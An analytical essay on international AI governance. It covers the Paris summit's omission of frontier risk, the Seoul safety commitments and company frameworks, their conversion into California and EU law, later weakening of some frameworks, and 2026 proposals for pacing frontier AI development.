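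The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded to this dilemma by telling governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A few days later he opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which is separate from the AI summit due there in 2027. The Miami Herald quotes him as saying that AI was spreading faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it".

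Guterres was talking about governance as a whole and also making a case for the UN's own process, which isn't obviously faster. In Paris, governments reaffirmed a commitment they had already made at the UN to set up the panel and the dialogue. The panel's first report and the first dialogue came 17 months after the Paris summit.

### Speed or politics at Paris

Critics of the Paris summit mostly accused governments of choosing to ignore frontier risk. Transformer leaked a draft of the statement the week before the summit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The organisers put the International AI Safety Report in a side event.

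The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a similar account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In his view the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk, and other groups had to hold talks on security threats in hotels around Paris. He admitted he had underestimated how far and how fast political priorities were changing. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also reports that leaders preferred to talk about action and innovation, even though the capabilities of frontier models had increased enormously since Bletchley.

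The strongest evidence for this explanation is that governments had already agreed on a paragraph about misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm at Bletchley. They could have copied it into the Paris statement without learning anything about o3 or R1. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, pointed out that France itself had signed that paragraph. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed the Paris statement, which omitted the warning.

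The French government also knew about the newer evidence. Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, co-signed a foreword to Bengio's report, which promised that "safety brings trust". EU delegations discussed all three of their drafts of the Paris statement after OpenAI announced o3, and two of them after R1 came out.

The text could also change very late. EU governments unanimously approved it on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The next day's version, in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), includes a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance. The final statement replaces it with a vaguer sentence about discussions in international forums. The drafters replaced that sentence in the last few days, so they could probably have added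 one about frontier AI if the signatories had wanted it.

The US and the UK refused to sign for reasons that had little to do with speed. A UK spokesperson said that the statement didn't offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. RUSI's commentary notes wide speculation that the US objected to the language on diversity and inclusion, and cites a Times report that the US had told the organisers not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the UN. The final text mentions the UN and AI's energy use but not existential risk, so if the Times was right, the French hosts accepted only the condition that matched their own preference.

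The hosts had a case for a wider agenda. Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the summit's working group on governance, brought together 29 states, along with companies and civil society groups, for seven months. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that they looked for points of consensus and deliberately took a "broad lens" that included safety frameworks. OpenAI hadn't yet released o1-preview seven months before Paris, so the breadth was probably planned from the start rather than a retreat by people surprised by the new models.

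*The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, called the move away from talk of existential threats a "welcome shift", but still judged the summit a missed opportunity. The wider agenda also helped to bring in more countries. More than twice as many signed at Paris as at Bletchley, and the United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. But Bletchley had covered frontier risk alongside healthcare, education and the digital divide, so a wide agenda didn't require governments to leave it out. And if the purpose was to deal with the harms that AI already causes, Paris didn't do that well either, since Ó hÉigeartaigh found those discussions "notably muted".

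The speed of AI progress could still have affected the politics. Wildeford quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thought policymakers couldn't grasp how soon powerful AI might arrive. If so, some of them may have dropped frontier risk because they were picturing the models of a year earlier. This is hard to rule out, but a better understanding of AI might not have made them more cautious. R1 showed that a company outside the US could nearly match OpenAI, which may have encouraged France to invest more and regulate less.

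If France had held the summit a month later, in March 2025, METR's evaluation of R1 would have been available, but the released version of o3 would not. Governments might have added a line about open reasoning models. The hosts would still have wanted to promote French AI, for which President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment at the summit, and the US would still have opposed a text about safety. Holding the summit a month earlier might have made more difference, because Joe Biden was US president until 20 January.

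## Can commitments that build from summit to summit make up for the delay?

Defenders of the summit series argue that a modest agreement is good enough if it leads to a stronger one. This approach, called ratcheting, makes progress through small commitments that each build on the last and are hard to withdraw.

The fullest case for this view is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shortly before the Paris summit. It calls the summits a "forcing function" because regular meetings create deadlines for companies and governments. Its main example is Seoul, where governments got companies to promise safety frameworks (published plans for handling severe risks) in time for Paris. The writers were close to the process, since organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo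 and two of the writers worked at Google DeepMind.

*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggested that locking in earlier commitments might matter more than strengthening them, because some participants might leave if governments demanded too much while the US was changing presidents. They thought the summit series had potentially saved years compared with building a traditional institution. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* similarly argued that governments would need a "nimble, iterative, and networked" process to keep pace with AI.

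All three pieces came out before Paris, when the first big deadline had not yet passed.

### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. It had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't stay below those thresholds.

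This approach suits a fast-moving technology better than a declaration does, because a company can set a threshold before anyone knows when a model will reach it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. That test works equally well for a model from 2024 or 2027. Brookings noted that the Seoul commitments were vaguer on testing and watermarking than earlier White House ones, but that the White House had not asked for thresholds.

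Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, before Bletchley, and METR had only three to compare in August 2024. The idea therefore predated the Seoul summit, but governments there gave many more companies a reason to adopt it.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked whether the 16 companies had met the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

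Four more companies have since signed. The table shows what all 20 had published by December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Published by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

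Ten of the original 16 companies are in the top row. That leaves six, the same as the number of F grades in February, so probably ten companies published something on time and none of the others caught up.

The deadline seems to have worked until it passed. More than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, according to the second Key Update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) already counted 12 companies in May, and the total was still 12 in December. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

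*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework. DeepSeek never signed. France hosted the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing, but couldn't get Mistral, its own best-known AI company, to comply.

### From pledge to law

Soft law is stronger if legislators later turn it into hard law, and they have begun to do so. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about 19 months after Seoul. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear what counts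 as a violation.

In Europe, the AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025). Signatories have to define measurable tiers of risk for each model, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so they have to add a tier whenever a model reaches the highest existing one. The code also calls for regular updates as models improve and says that companies will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art". This is a fairly literal form of ratcheting, because the legal standard rises when the best companies improve.

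Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers took effect 803 days (just over 26 months) after the companies signed at Seoul. That is fast for law but slow for AI, since METR's time horizon would have grown about 70-fold in that period if it doubled every 131 days.

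The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the summit. California's legislature passed a previous AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, in August 2024. That was only three months after Seoul, so legislators there were probably already working on the subject.

Seoul more plausibly affected the details. The AI Act left open much of what developers should do, and by the time the EU published its code, 12 companies had written frameworks that the drafters could learn from. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU rules, California's law and New York's RAISE Act. Legislators can also more easily require something that most of the leading companies already say they do. Europe would probably have passed a law without Seoul, but with fewer examples to draw on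 and more resistance from companies.

### Does the ratchet hold?

Commitments that build from summit to summit should stop companies from loosening their frameworks, but several have done so. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as an AI system greatly speeding up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to check.

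The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so the two companies seem not to have met even that condition. Still, a weaker public document doesn't prove that a company is less careful in practice.

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed, it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It did give reasons, which Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports as "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. California's law was already in force, but it mainly requires transparency and doesn't make competitors pause. The change weakened a commitment close to the strongest promise in the Seoul text, made by the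 company with the highest grade from The Midas Project.

Competition could even weaken the commitments over time. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If one company lowers its standards under such rules, the others have grounds to lower theirs.

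California's law doesn't fully solve this problem, because it punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The European code is stronger here because it sets some requirements for what a framework must contain.

Many companies promised little in their frameworks to begin with. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight, though the Seoul text calls for both. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. This is a demanding standard for a new industry, and Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop it. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much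 better without inventing anything.

It is also unclear how much the frameworks reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply, partly because there are no standard external audits. The best evidence in the frameworks' favour is that several developers added extra safeguards in 2025, acting on promises they had made before their models had the capabilities in question.

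Governments made less progress than companies. At Seoul, governments set a goal of developing proposals on severe AI risks to discuss before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contains no such proposals and sets no new deadline for the companies that had missed the old one.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that broader agendas would make it harder for each host to build on the last summit. New Delhi fits that warning, because the new commitments companies made there did not add to the Seoul commitments on severe risks. Thirteen companies made these commitments, some of them due by the next summit, according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026). They promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

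### Would faster summits help?

In their memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues considered keeping the original six-month summit cycle but decided against it. Frequent summits let governments respond sooner, but leave less time to prepare and to carry out earlier promises, and countries with small budgets may struggle to take part. The memo warns that without more staff and preparation, summits could become "repetitive" and "substanceless".

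It proposes annual summits with smaller technical meetings in between. At these meetings, officials and experts from the leading AI countries would review new scientific evidence, check progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next summit. The drawback is that other countries would have less influence.

There is a precedent for meeting between summits. In November 2024, between Seoul and Paris, the UK's AI safety institute and GovAI held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. A similar meeting in 2026 would have been useful to governments. Six months after New Delhi, it would have come about four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, while the Geneva summit will come 14 months after.

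Technical meetings wouldn't have solved the problem at Paris, where the hosts knew about the newest models and chose to leave frontier AI out of the statement. Other proposals in the memo are more relevant to that problem. The leading AI countries would set a lasting agenda for advanced AI, while each host would choose the other topics. A small permanent staff would track commitments, and three successive hosts would plan together. But hosts would still have the final say over what their summit produced, so a determined host could ignore the agenda.

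Eighteen months later, several of the same people reviewed the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the growing number of participants and the announcement of hosts through 2028, which should help with planning. But they noted that each host still controlled the agenda and that the series still had no permanent staff, and they repeated their call for technical meetings.

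### Would slower AI help?

Governments could also get more time if developers slowed down. Marchant doubted that this would work for a technology with great economic value, but some companies have recently become more open to it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei issued a call to "pace the frontier". On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

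These limits would work much like the thresholds in a safety framework, except that competitors would share them. Sharing them could reduce the competitive pressure Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. The limits would also tie the pace of development to safeguards instead of to the date of the next summit.

To make this work, companies would have to agree on how to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable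 without making it better at predicting text.

The history of reasoning models supports Kaplan's last point. OpenAI built o1 with this kind of training, so a limit based on perplexity might have missed one of the most important advances between Seoul and Paris. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but that doesn't weaken the objection. A set of tests for dangerous abilities would probably work better, though companies would find it harder to agree on one.

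A limit would also have to cover nearly every leading developer, because otherwise the companies that accepted it would slow down while the rest caught up. The record since Seoul suggests that Chinese companies would be especially hard to include.

### New promises in November 2026

Governments can make new agreements between summits. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

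The Paris Call's promise about alerts is more specific than the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only "to work toward information sharing". But the Call is weaker in other ways. It sets no common limits on risk, and ten companies signed it, compared with 16 at Seoul. Google and Meta signed at Seoul but did not sign the Call, and neither the US nor China joined. It also has no deadlines, which is a serious weakness because the deadline was the part of the Seoul commitments that most clearly got companies to act.

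On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can bring in far more countries than the summits. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

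But Guterres is asking for much more than governments asked for at Seoul, where each company could write its own framework. Countries would have to agree on a shared one. Dennis and colleagues thought the UN was poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that such agreements have become harder to reach. Guterres's deadline falls five months after the Geneva summit, the only scheduled summit at which governments could prepare for it.
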